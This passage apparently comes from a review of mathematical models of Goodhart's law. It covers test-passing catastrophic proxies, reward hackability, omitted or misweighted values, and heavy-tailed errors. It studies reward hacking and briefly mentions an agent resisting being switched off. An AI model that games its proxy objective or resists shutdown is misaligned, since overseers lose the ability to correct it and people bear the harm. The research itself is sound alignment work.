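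They call V *catastrophic* if the expected U falls to its lowest feasible value in the limit, whichever optimizer the agent uses and wherever it starts. In a milder version, V is η-catastrophic if the expected U ends up no higher than η, so the regret is at least the best achievable U minus η. The definition is demanding because a proxy that leads to ruin under only some optimizers doesn't qualify.

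The finite model has a fixed number of outcomes, and U and V both score them from 0 for the worst imaginable outcome to 1 for the best. The test limits the share of outcomes at which V differs from U. Theorem 4.1 shows that if no feasible outcome is perfect, so that U is always below 1, and U is not the same everywhere, then a catastrophic proxy can pass as soon as the test tolerates one wrong outcome. Such a proxy is a copy of U with the score of the worst feasible outcome changed to 1. That outcome is now the only maximum, so every optimizer chooses it. Because this proxy differs from U at only one outcome, a test strict enough to exclude it would exclude every function except U.

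Their railway junction with two switches works this way.

| Setting of the switches | True utility U | Proxy V |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A maximizer of V crashes the trains. An error in one case out of four is not rare, but with ten switches the misjudged collision is one setting in 1,024. Suppose V is right about the other 1,023, a third of which are worth 0.9, a third 0.7 and a third 0.4. If an agent starts from a random setting and follows the e^(kV) rule, its expected U rises from 0.67 at k = 0 to 0.88 at k = 20, then drops to 0.46 at k = 58 and 0.01 at k = 100.

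Making the collision rarer only delays the collapse, and not by much. With a thousand times as many harmless settings in the same proportions, the agent would reach the halfway point at a k of about 127, up from 58, because each increase in k multiplies the odds of a collision. An agent that stops short of maximizing is much safer. Cross and colleagues suggest designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options. A quantilizer that drew from the top tenth of the 1,024 settings would cause the collision only about one time in a hundred.

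Theorem 4.2 allows for perfect outcomes, where U equals 1, and assumes that U takes at least three different values. A catastrophic proxy then has to be wrong about every perfect outcome and at least one other outcome. V can't go above 1, so if it scores one perfect outcome correctly, that outcome ties for the highest score and some optimizer will choose it. If 100 of the 1,024 settings were perfect, V would have to be wrong about at least 101 settings, or nearly 10% of the total.

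This result is more encouraging, although the protection comes partly from the strict definition of "catastrophic". Suppose V scores the 100 perfect settings correctly but also gives the collision a 1. V is not catastrophic under that definition, because some optimizers would choose a perfect setting, but a maximizer that broke the tie the wrong way would still crash the trains. The theorem also relies on V never exceeding 1.

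### The thin spike

Real situations usually vary continuously, so Cross and colleagues also model the world as a point in an n-dimensional cube, with one dimension for each way the world can vary. Here U and V are continuous functions, and each reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere in the cube. The test draws points from a sampling distribution with a probability density. V passes if the chance that it differs from U by more than a tolerance α at a drawn point is below a limit β.

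Theorem 5.1 states that for every such U, and for every α and β between 0 and 1, however small, a catastrophic proxy passes. They build one as follows:

1. Trim the extremes of U slightly, so that its values run from λ to 1 − λ, where λ is no more than half of α. The trimmed function stays within the tolerance everywhere.
2. Find a point where U is 0, the worst possible, and add a narrow cone there that rises to exactly 1.
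3. Add a second narrow cone at some other point that goes down to exactly 0, so that V still uses the whole scale.
4. Make both cones narrower until the chance that a sample lands in either of them is below β.

V now reaches 1 at only one point, where U is at its minimum of 0. As optimization pressure increases, any optimizer concentrates its probability around that point. Because U is continuous, it is also close to 0 nearby, so the expected U falls to 0.

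Suppose the world has one dimension, samples are drawn uniformly at random, α is 0.01 and β is 0.0001. The two cones together can take up just under a ten-thousandth of the line. A tester who draws 1,000 points will miss both cones about nine times in ten.

In one dimension the spike has to be extremely thin, but in many dimensions it can be fairly wide and still fill very little of the space. A ball with a radius of 0.1 inside a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes up less than a billionth of the volume, so an evenly spread sample would almost never hit it, even though its diameter is a fifth of the cube's width. The steepness of the spike is therefore a weaker reason for dismissing the construction in many dimensions than in one.

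Theorem 5.1 is consistent with the 2ε proof. At the tip of the spike, V is 1 and U is 0, so the uniform error is 1, the largest possible on this scale. The bound on regret is then 2, which is more than anyone could lose. A random sample rarely shows a difference between the spiked proxy and U, but the 2ε bound is useful only when the error is small everywhere. The railway proxy has the same problem, with an error of 1.0 at the collision. Both are failures of generalization in Wentworth's sense, since V is accurate in the cases people are likely to check but useless in the case the maximizer seeks out.

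A tester who knew exactly which outcome was worst could test it every time. If there is only one such outcome, this rules out complete catastrophe. It rules out little else, because for any η above 0, an η-catastrophic proxy can still pass if its spike is close to the worst outcome.

These theorems prove only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and Cross and colleagues expect that the most natural proxies to pass a strict test would be well aligned with human values. But a proxy can be very bad without being catastrophic in their sense. A spike on any mediocre outcome would make a maximizer pursue it too, and in most worlds mediocre outcomes are far more common than the single worst one. The theorems therefore show that a low rate of observed error can't by itself make a full maximizer safe. How the maximizer fares depends on how likely large errors are, which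 is a statistical question.

### When a proxy can never mislead

The designers could settle for a weaker guarantee than low regret, namely that no policy change that raises V also lowers U. Progress on the proxy would then be at worst useless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if it meets this condition and *hackable* if V and U rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders.

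Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a set of rooms with a higher V never has a lower U. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much. A proxy can also ignore how much the rooms differ in value. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. In this example, the details that a proxy leaves out are harmless as long as they matter less in total than any single detail it keeps.

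But the robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen is no longer unhackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, has an expected V of 0.1 and an expected U of 0.1. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, has a V of 0 and a U of 1, so the proxy ranks it below the first robot even though its U is higher.

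Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They assume that U is not constant and that the agent can vary the probabilities of its actions freely, if only within a small range. The only unhackable proxies are then those that rank all the available policies exactly as U does and those that give them all the same score. The proof again treats the two objectives as arrows in the space of action frequencies. Unless the arrows point the same way, some small change in behaviour moves the agent forward along V and backward along U, and an agent that can adjust its probabilities in every direction can make that change.

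The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, at least two actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. The agent must also be able to reach every situation. Beyond that, the theorem assumes nothing about how actions lead from one situation to another. The theorem still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because the agent can still vary its policy somewhat in every direction.

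If the agent has a finite list of policies to choose from, and they do not all lie on one line in the space of action frequencies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to U. Turning the arrow for U gradually towards an objective that reverses the order of two policies, and stopping as soon as any pair ties, gives such a proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition about the line, which was missing from the original theorem. It also shows that when the error is in the agent's model of the world, the same conditions do not guarantee a useful model that is free of reversals.

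The main theorem shows that almost any error makes a proxy hackable, but this doesn't prove that value is fragile, because the definition of hackability ignores the size of the harm. Suppose the kitchen and the attic are each worth 1 to the owner, but the robot's proxy counts the kitchen as 0.99. The proxy ranks a robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.995, above one that always cleans only the kitchen. The owner prefers the second robot, but this reversal lowers the true value by only 0.005. The 2ε proof limits the harm from any such reversal. If V is within ε of U for every policy, then moving to a policy with a higher V can lower U by at most 2ε, so a hackable proxy may cause only a negligible loss when ε is small.

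Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a behaviour with a low V and a high U as evidence against the proxy even if no agent would ever discover it. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They still conclude that designers can't rely on a learned reward being safe to optimize without limit, and they recommend restricting the available policies or the amount of optimization.

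*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, that is closer to what most people worry about. It considers only proxies that correlate with U under some reference policy, such as the agent's present behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes V achieves less U than the reference policy does. Both proxies from the dinner example are hackable by the strict standard, because even proxy A ranks the pasta above the curry. Proxy A is not hackable by the looser standard if the reference policy is the household's usual eating habits, since pasta every night is worth 0.88 and the usual habits average 0.69. Proxy B is still hackable, even though its correlation with U under those habits is 0.89.

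## Models in which the objective omits or misweighs something valued

The worst-case proofs allow V to be wrong about any outcome, including in ways nobody would expect from real designers. A more common mistake is to leave out something people value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compares this to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for.

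The remark does not specify when this happens or how much is lost. There are answers in later models for particular kinds of omission, and the losses range from half a percent to 100 percent.

### Competition for limited resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) describe the world by a list of attributes, and U rises with each of them. Increasing any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a lower bound. The designers give the agent a proxy, V, that includes only some of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. The agent then changes the world gradually, staying within the resource limit, until V is as high as possible. The model assumes nothing else about the agent's route.

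In their example, an online service recommends content to its users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space, so each extra unit of an attribute uses up more of the 100 than the one before. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement quality.

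Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. Suppose well-being, which V omits, were still above its lower bound. The agent could raise V by reducing well-being slightly and spending the freed resources on revenue, so V was not yet at its maximum. The argument holds however carefully the designers weighted the attributes they included.

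The proof requires the attributes to compete, because an agent has no reason to lower an omitted attribute if doing so frees nothing it can use. Neth points out that the proof also covers proxies that merely correlate with what people want, because it never assumes that U rises with the attributes in V. Suppose a school wants only understanding, but V counts only test scores because the two usually go together. If they compete for the same classroom time, maximizing scores drives understanding to its minimum, and the correlation disappears.

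Theorem 1 doesn't establish whether the final state is bad, so we need a numerical example. Suppose every attribute in the recommendation example has a lower bound of zero. The best state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. An agent that maximizes revenue plus engagement quality ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

The total may rise a good deal before it falls. Suppose the service starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. If the agent moves attention evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement quality, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar rise and fall. In their example, the service ends up worse than it started whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

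### Adding values and multiplying them

If the designers omit only well-being, the other three attributes rise to about 5.77 each and the total is 17.3. The loss is only 13%, even though the proxy omits a quarter of what the designers care about, because the agent shifts the freed attention to the other attributes they value.

When there are more attributes, omitting one reduces the total by an even smaller fraction. With 100 attributes under the same limit, the best state has 1 of each, for a total of 100. An agent that ignores one of them reaches 99.5, a loss of about 0.5%. In general, maximizing a proxy that adds up J of L attributes yields a fraction √(J/L) of the best total. Ignoring ten of 100 attributes lowers the total by 5%, and ignoring half of them lowers it by 29%.

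Those figures look reassuring only if the designers can list most of what matters. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that this gets much harder when an AI system can use many tools. The paper builds on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks shift effort from the tasks that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure. It assumes that the number of ways an agent's work can be good or bad grows combinatorially with the number of tools, while the number of checks grows at most linearly. For example, suppose each pair of tools can interact in one way that matters, and the designers add one check per tool. They cover 10 of 45 interactions with 10 tools, but only 100 of 4,950 with 100 tools, for which the formula for added values gives a loss of 86%.

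Suppose U is now the product of the attributes instead of their sum. The best state still has 5 of each attribute, but an agent that ignores well-being now ends with a U of zero. The table shows how U changes as the agent lowers well-being from 5 toward zero and divides the freed attention equally among the other three attributes.

| Well-being | U as a share of the best, if attributes add | U as a share of the best, if attributes multiply |
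|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% |
| 3 | 98% | 80% |
| 2 | 95% | 58% |
| 1 | 91% | 30% |
| 0 | 87% | 0% |

Either way, the first unit of well-being is cheap to lose, because a small move away from the best state hardly changes U. The difference is at the end. Having 99 other attributes is no protection if they all multiply, since one zero makes the whole product zero. (Strictly, a product breaks the model's rule that U always rises with each attribute, because once one attribute is zero the others stop mattering. Adding a tiny multiple of the sum would fix this and leave the figures almost unchanged.)

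Wrong weights do much less harm than omissions here. If V counts revenue twice in the product, the agent ends with about 6.3 of revenue and 4.5 of everything else, and loses about 9%.

Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the long-term future could be, discusses how a single flaw might spoil an otherwise wonderful future. Its examples include a world of happy and free clones, which lacks diversity, and a world of many different kinds of happy but engineered drones, which lacks freedom. One model it suggests is that a future's value is the product of several factors. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.02. If five factors each independently take a random value between 0 and 1, the expected product is about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034.

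Yudkowsky's argument about boredom and consciousness depends on values combining by something like multiplication. Some human values probably add up and others multiply, but none of these models provides evidence about the proportions. To predict the damage from an omission, we would therefore need to know both what people value and which of those things can make up for the lack of others.

The lower bound matters too. If something outside the agent's control kept well-being from falling below 1, an agent that ignored well-being would still achieve 30% of the best product.

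### Losses without a lower limit

In the recommendation example, the total can't end below 14.1 if the proxy mentions two attributes. Allowing negative well-being wouldn't change this, because the square of a negative number is positive, so negative well-being would use up attention as well. (For the same reason, the example fits the model's assumptions only while the attributes are at least zero.)

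In Neth's world of happiness x and beauty y, by contrast, U is x + y and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, so lowering beauty always allows a little more happiness. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends with a U of 4.25 if beauty has a lower bound of 0, about −5.7 if the bound is −10, and about −95.7 if it is −100. When the bound drops from −10 to −100, the agent gives up 90 units of beauty for less than 0.0001 units of happiness.

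Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives a condition under which losses can grow like this. The condition is that, for every level of U, the set of states that meet the resource limit and have at least that much U is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edges. Roughly, if we go far enough in any direction, we reach a state that is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any omitted attribute and any level of U, however low, fully optimizing the proxy takes U to that level or below when the bound on that attribute is low enough.

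The proof works by comparing the agent's final state with the best that V could do among acceptable states:

1. Call a state acceptable if it is feasible and its U is at least the chosen level.
2. By compactness, if there are any acceptable states, one of them has the highest V.
3. From that state, the agent can lower the omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that V mentions, as long as the lower bound leaves room. This gives a higher V than any acceptable state has.
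4. The agent keeps going until V is as high as possible, so its final state is not acceptable.

The converse also holds. If compactness fails, some incomplete proxy can be optimized without pushing U below every level. Neth gives a simple case in which the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, U is x + 2y and V is y. Each unit of x that the agent gives up allows one more unit of y, which counts twice as much in U, so U keeps rising however far the agent reduces x.

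Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect trouble when further increases in an attribute add less value or use more resources. They measure an attribute's sensitivity, which is the U gained from a small increase in it divided by the resources the increase uses. In the recommendation example, an attribute at 1 has seven times the sensitivity of an attribute at 7. Moving attention from the one at 7 to the one at 1 therefore raises U at first, but each further shift adds less, and shifts lower U once the attribute that started at 1 is the higher of the two.

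### Neth's replacements for compactness

Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it can hold even when maximizing the proxy does no harm. For example, the world of happiness and beauty satisfies compactness, but an agent that starts with 2 of each makes that world better by maximizing the proxy, because beauty can't fall below zero. Theorem 2 describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, and in the actual world they may not be.

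The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every U that has a lowest possible value. Suppose we rescale x + y to between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which preserves the ranking of states. An agent that starts with 3 of each and maximizes happiness still makes things worse, lowering U from 0.998 to 0.986. But compactness now fails, because no state has a U below zero. This suggests that the unlimited losses in Theorem 2 depend partly on the scale we choose for U, as well as on what people prefer.

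Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state where U is highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. A full maximizer of V then can't reach the best state, because it drives all the omitted attributes to their lower bounds. The condition is mild, and it depends only on which states are best, so it still holds after any rescaling that keeps the same states at the top.

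Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is now above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the present state of the world. Maximizing V must then eventually make things worse than they are now. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Many more papers might make up for a small drop in the significance of each, but no number of papers can make up for significance falling to its minimum.

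The plausibility of Actual Balance depends on how values combine. If they add up, the condition can be very demanding. When the recommendation proxy omits only well-being, the best state without any well-being totals 17.3, so the condition holds only if the service already scores more than 17.3 out of 20. With 100 attributes and one omission, the present world would have to be within about 0.5% of the best possible. If values multiply, any state with a missing attribute is worthless, so the condition holds as long as the present world has some value. Neth's department resembles this multiplicative case.

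Actual Balance is enough to guarantee eventual harm, but a proxy can also do harm when the condition fails. In the earlier case where the proxy omits both diversity and well-being, the total falls from 16 to 14.1. Neither attribute meets the condition in that case, because a state that lacks only well-being can total 17.3, and so can one that lacks only diversity.

The two conditions correspond to Neth's two measures of loss. Minimal Balance ensures that ideal proxy loss (regret) is positive. Actual Balance ensures that actual proxy loss (the drop in U from the present state to the final one) is positive.

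In the case that starts at 16, the ideal proxy loss is 5.9 and the actual proxy loss is 1.9. If the service had started with 3 of each attribute, for a total of 12, the ideal loss would still be 5.9, but the actual loss would be −2.1. If several states tie for the highest V, Neth suggests using the one with the lowest U as a worst case.

Ideal proxy loss helps designers decide whether a better objective is worth finding. If finding and maximizing the true utility used up 3 units of U, it would be worthwhile here, because the proxy loses 5.9.

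### How soon, and what could prevent it

All of these theorems describe where the agent ends up, but not how quickly it gets there. Neth emphasizes that deriving a rate would require much stronger assumptions about how the agent moves from state to state. Two agents with the same flawed proxy could reach the same bad state, one after a day and the other after a thousand years, and U could rise for most of that time or fall from the start. The theorems therefore can't predict how an agent will behave at a given level of optimization pressure.

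Stopping early can help a great deal. If the designers halted the recommendation agent when all four attributes reached 5, they would get the full 20. Limited capabilities can have a similar effect by keeping the agent away from the extremes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* adds that a sufficiently capable agent with a low-information proxy would do better to follow the best policy it could choose without the proxy.

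Neth suggests that designers who can't measure U might still notice whether it is rising or falling, and switch the agent off when it starts to fall. This requires far less information than specifying a correct objective. The approach fails if the agent resists being switched off, if the harm is delayed, or if something unrelated is also changing U.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider preventing the agent from changing the attributes that its proxy omits. If the proxy V is U with those attributes fixed at their current values, every gain in V is then an equal gain in U. The designers can also change the proxy from time to time. For suitably smooth problems, the two methods together reach the best state if each new proxy includes the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity.

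The recommendation example shows how well this can work. The service starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. The designers first have the agent maximize revenue plus diversity while holding the other two fixed. Revenue and diversity both go to 5, and the total rises from 16 to 18. The designers then have it maximize engagement quality plus well-being in the same way, and the total reaches 20. Each proxy omits half of what matters, but the agent can't reduce the omitted attributes to increase the ones it is maximizing.

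Without the restriction, changing the proxy is less reliable. An agent might destroy much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the designers could react, and the best worst-case strategy against such an agent is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee some improvement if the agent wastes nothing, moves slowly and always works on the attributes with the highest sensitivity. Neth objects that designers who could measure every attribute and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. Stopping an agent from affecting attributes that nobody can list is also hard.

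### Every attribute included, at the wrong exchange rate

Even an objective that includes everything the designers value may weigh those things wrongly. Cross and colleagues study this case using what they call tradeoff proxies, which rise with every attribute that U rises with but may trade one attribute for another at a different rate. The agent measures every attribute accurately. Unlike the proxies in their theorems about rare errors, a tradeoff proxy can't prefer a state that is worse in every respect.

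A maximizer of such a proxy always ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. A tradeoff proxy is η-catastrophic if it always leaves expected U at η or below in the limit. By their Theorem 6.1, if the attributes can't grow or shrink without limit, then for any η below the best achievable U, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a U of η or less. So the worst state on the frontier is the worst outcome that a tradeoff proxy can guarantee.

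To prove this, Cross and colleagues choose any state on the frontier and construct a V for which it is the unique maximum. No feasible state is better than the chosen state on one attribute and at least as good on all the others, so they can draw a surface of equal V that touches the feasible states only at the chosen one, with the rest on its lower side.

One example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. It values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. Every point on the curved frontier between the two is optimal for some proxy objective that trades one off against the other. This includes the end where the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its minimum, even though the agent values satisfaction.

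The recommendation service has similar corners, including one with 10 of revenue and nothing else, for a total of 10. A proxy equal to revenue plus one-hundredth of the square of each other attribute increases with all four attributes, but its maximum is at that corner. Maximizing it loses half of the best total, and no tradeoff proxy can do worse here, because 10 is the lowest total on the frontier. With 100 attributes, the same kind of corner would lose 90%.

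Total catastrophe requires an unusual feasible region. The lowest feasible U would have to lie on the frontier, so no feasible state could be worse in every respect. The recommendation example does have such a state, with zero of everything. Cross and colleagues show that regions without such a state exist, but they don't consider them very natural. They say the same of regions where no tradeoff proxy does any harm, such as a box, in which every attribute can reach its maximum at once.

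Theorem 6.1 allows the weights to be very wrong. V can give satisfaction a millionth of the weight the owners give it and still count as a tradeoff proxy. The theorem shows that knowing what people value isn't enough without knowing how much they value it, but it doesn't show that a *slightly* wrong exchange rate is dangerous. To show that, we would have to limit the error in the weights, for instance by requiring a small angle between the two objectives.

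In the recommendation example, small errors in the weights are almost harmless. Suppose V gives the wrong weight to revenue and the correct weight of 1 to everything else.

| Weight on revenue | Final total | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.00 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 19.98 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 18.90 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 12.81 | 36.0% |
| 100 | 10.30 | 48.5% |

The loss from a 10% error is much smaller than the worst-case bound. With a weight of 1.1, the discrepancy ranges from 0 to 1, so the regret can be at most 1, but it is actually about 0.02.

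The loss is this small only if the frontier is curved. Cross and colleagues give an example with two attributes, a and b, where U = 2a + b and V = a + 2b. If a² + b² can be at most 100, a maximizer of V achieves 80% of the best possible U. If instead a + b can be at most 10, the frontier is a straight line, so the maximizer puts everything into b and achieves only 50%.

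## Statistical models of selecting on a noisy objective

To use the models of omitted and misweighted values, we have to know what is wrong with the objective, and usually we don't. A statistical model instead treats each option's V as its U plus a random error. The optimizer picks options with high V, for example by drawing N candidates and keeping the one that scores highest, or by accepting any option above a threshold. This is the regressional case, which Garrabrant considers the most benign. The loss can still range from negligible to everything that optimization had gained, depending mostly on how often very large errors occur.

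### Normal errors

Suppose U is a standard normal variable, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the error is an independent normal variable with a mean of 0 and a variance of s². The optimizer finds an option with V = v. We can work out how much of v is true utility:

1. The probability of a U near u together with an error of v − u is proportional to e^(−u²/2) × e^(−(v − u)²/(2s²)).
2. This product peaks where u²/2 + (v − u)²/(2s²) is lowest, which is where u = (v − u)/s².
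3. Solving for u gives u = v/(1 + s²).
4. The product is itself a bell curve in u, so the average of u is at the peak.

Expected U is therefore 1/(1 + s²) of V, however high V is. If the error's variance is 1% of U's, expected U is 99% of V.

The regret is even smaller than this suggests. On average, a maximizer that picks the candidate with the highest V gets 1/√(1 + s²) of the U it would have got by picking on U, or 99.5% when s² is 0.01. Among 1,000 candidates, the highest U averages 3.24 and the maximizer averages 3.22; among a million, the averages are 4.86 and 4.84. For small errors, the proportional loss is about s²/2, so halving the typical size of the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

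V does become a weaker guide to U among the options it ranks highest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that, among the top fraction of options by V, the correlation between U and V falls towards zero as the fraction shrinks. In the normal case it falls extremely slowly. By the paper's rule of thumb, V remains useful until the fraction is about e^(−1/(2s²)), or roughly one option in 5 × 10^21 when s is 0.1. Even beyond that point, choosing a higher V still raises expected U.

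### Heavy-tailed errors

Let the error instead be 0.01 times a Pareto variable of exponent 2, which exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1. In most respects this error is smaller than the normal one. Its average size is 0.02, compared with 0.08 for a normal error with s = 0.1, and 99% of the errors are below 0.1. A tester comparing U and V on a thousand options would almost always find a correlation above 0.99. But one error in 10,000 exceeds 1, and one in a million exceeds 10, which a standard normal U practically never reaches.

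Among N candidates, the largest error is typically about 0.01 × √N, because one candidate in N has an error that large. The best U is about √(2 ln N), which grows far more slowly. With 10,000 candidates the largest error is about 1 and the best U about 4. The two meet near 250,000 candidates, when both are about 5. If we halve every error, they meet at about 1.1 million. (The formula for the best U runs slightly high, so both crossings really come about a fifth sooner.)

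The following table gives the expected U of the candidate with the highest V.

| Candidates | Best U available | Normal error, s = 0.1 | Pareto error | Pareto error, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 10,000,000 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

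With up to a thousand candidates, the different errors give indistinguishable results. With the full Pareto error, U then peaks and falls back almost to 0, the value of a randomly chosen option. The decline starts well before 250,000 candidates because, in some draws, an option with a huge error already has the highest V. Halving the error means it takes a little over four times as many candidates for the same thing to happen. Shrinking a Pareto error only delays the failure, whereas with normal errors picking by V works for any number of candidates.

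This is because a very high V, the sum of U and the error, has different likely causes in the two cases. If U and the error are both normal with equal variance, a V of 10 most likely consists of 5 from each, since a single value of 10 is far rarer than two values of 5. If the error is heavy-tailed, a very high V is by far most likely to come from one extreme error, so it provides almost no information about U.

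*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for an optimizer that accepts any option with V above a threshold. Theorem 5 applies when the error is independent of U and has a heavy, fairly regular tail, and U's tail is lighter by more than a factor proportional to the threshold. As the threshold rises, expected U then returns to its ordinary average. Theorem 6 covers independent errors with tails lighter than any exponential curve, including normal errors. Expected U then rises without limit, as long as U has a finite mean and no upper limit. In the paper, "catastrophic" means losing all the gain from optimizing. With independent errors, the result is no worse than not having optimized, though that may still be bad if the optimizer used up resources or if a random outcome is dangerous.

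El-Mhamdi and Hoang get a similar curve when U lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, as the Pareto error does. The error's standard deviation is 1/256 of U's. Expected U rises close to its maximum and then falls sharply to 0.5, its average without optimization. With an exponential error, which is on the boundary between light and heavy tails, expected U rises and then stays level at about 0.99.

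For the power-law case, they suggest a rough limit: the top fraction an optimizer keeps should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between U and V. With a correlation of 0.9, it should keep at least about the top half, and with 0.99, at least the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures assume that U has an upper limit. If U also follows a power law, with a somewhat lighter tail than the error's, the harm starts only around the top one in four million. If U has the heavier tail, V becomes a better guide to U as selection gets stricter.

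Heavy-tailed errors can come from a small mistake in a model. In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The designers underestimate this drift when they calculate the user's satisfaction, and V is the result of their calculation. Across the sampled algorithms, V and U had a correlation of 0.8. Yet of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one with the highest V had a U of 986, while the highest U was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this simple model as compelling evidence about real recommendation systems, but they suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users often produces heavy tails.

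### Errors that depend on the true value

The models so far assume that the errors are independent of U, which is implausible in many real cases. Designers fit V to familiar options, and unfamiliar ones may be both worse and more overrated. An expert who judges ordinary research proposals well may be fooled by one written to manipulate its readers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and distinguishes four outcomes as the threshold on V rises.

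| Outcome | What happens as the threshold on V rises | An example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | V keeps a positive correlation with U among the accepted options, and expected U approaches its maximum | Power laws for both, with the heavier tail for U |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but expected U still approaches its maximum | Normal U and normal error |
| Weak | Expected U stays below some level short of its maximum | Normal U and Pareto error |
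| Strong | Expected U falls to its minimum | Large errors that come only with very low U |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier paper uses "strong" for any case where the correlation turns negative, so the Pareto example is strong by that definition but weak by the newer one.

Dependence between U and the error does little harm if the two are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of U, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if better options tend to be more overrated. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when the threshold is high, expected U is about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the threshold. With a = 1 and b = 0.01, this ratio is 99% if c is 0, about 95% if c is 0.05, and about 104% if c is −0.05, where V underrates the best options. The ratio can be negative only if the error varies more than U. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, each extra point of V lowers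 expected U by a quarter of a point.

Outside the jointly normal case, even light-tailed errors can stop expected U from growing without limit as V rises. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which U is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of U. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when U is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high values of V then nearly always come from mediocre options with large errors, because an error of 10 is much more common than a U of 10. As V rises, expected U approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because a high V takes a smaller error when U is near 1. If the errors were independent of U, expected U would grow without limit.

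In the same example, nearly all the gain disappears at high thresholds if errors occur only when U is between −0.1 and 0.1. The average U of the accepted options rises to about 1.5 when the threshold is near 1.75, then falls below 0.1 when the threshold reaches 4. If every option had errors this large, independent of U, the average at a threshold of 4 would be about 1 and still rising. Making V perfectly accurate for the best options therefore worsens the result of optimizing V, because those options no longer get the lucky errors they need to compete with options whose U is near 0.

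Dependence between the error and U can also take expected U below its starting level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of U, but a heavier tail where U is lower. As selection becomes stricter, expected U falls without limit. A test that measured only the error's mean and variance would not detect this dependence.

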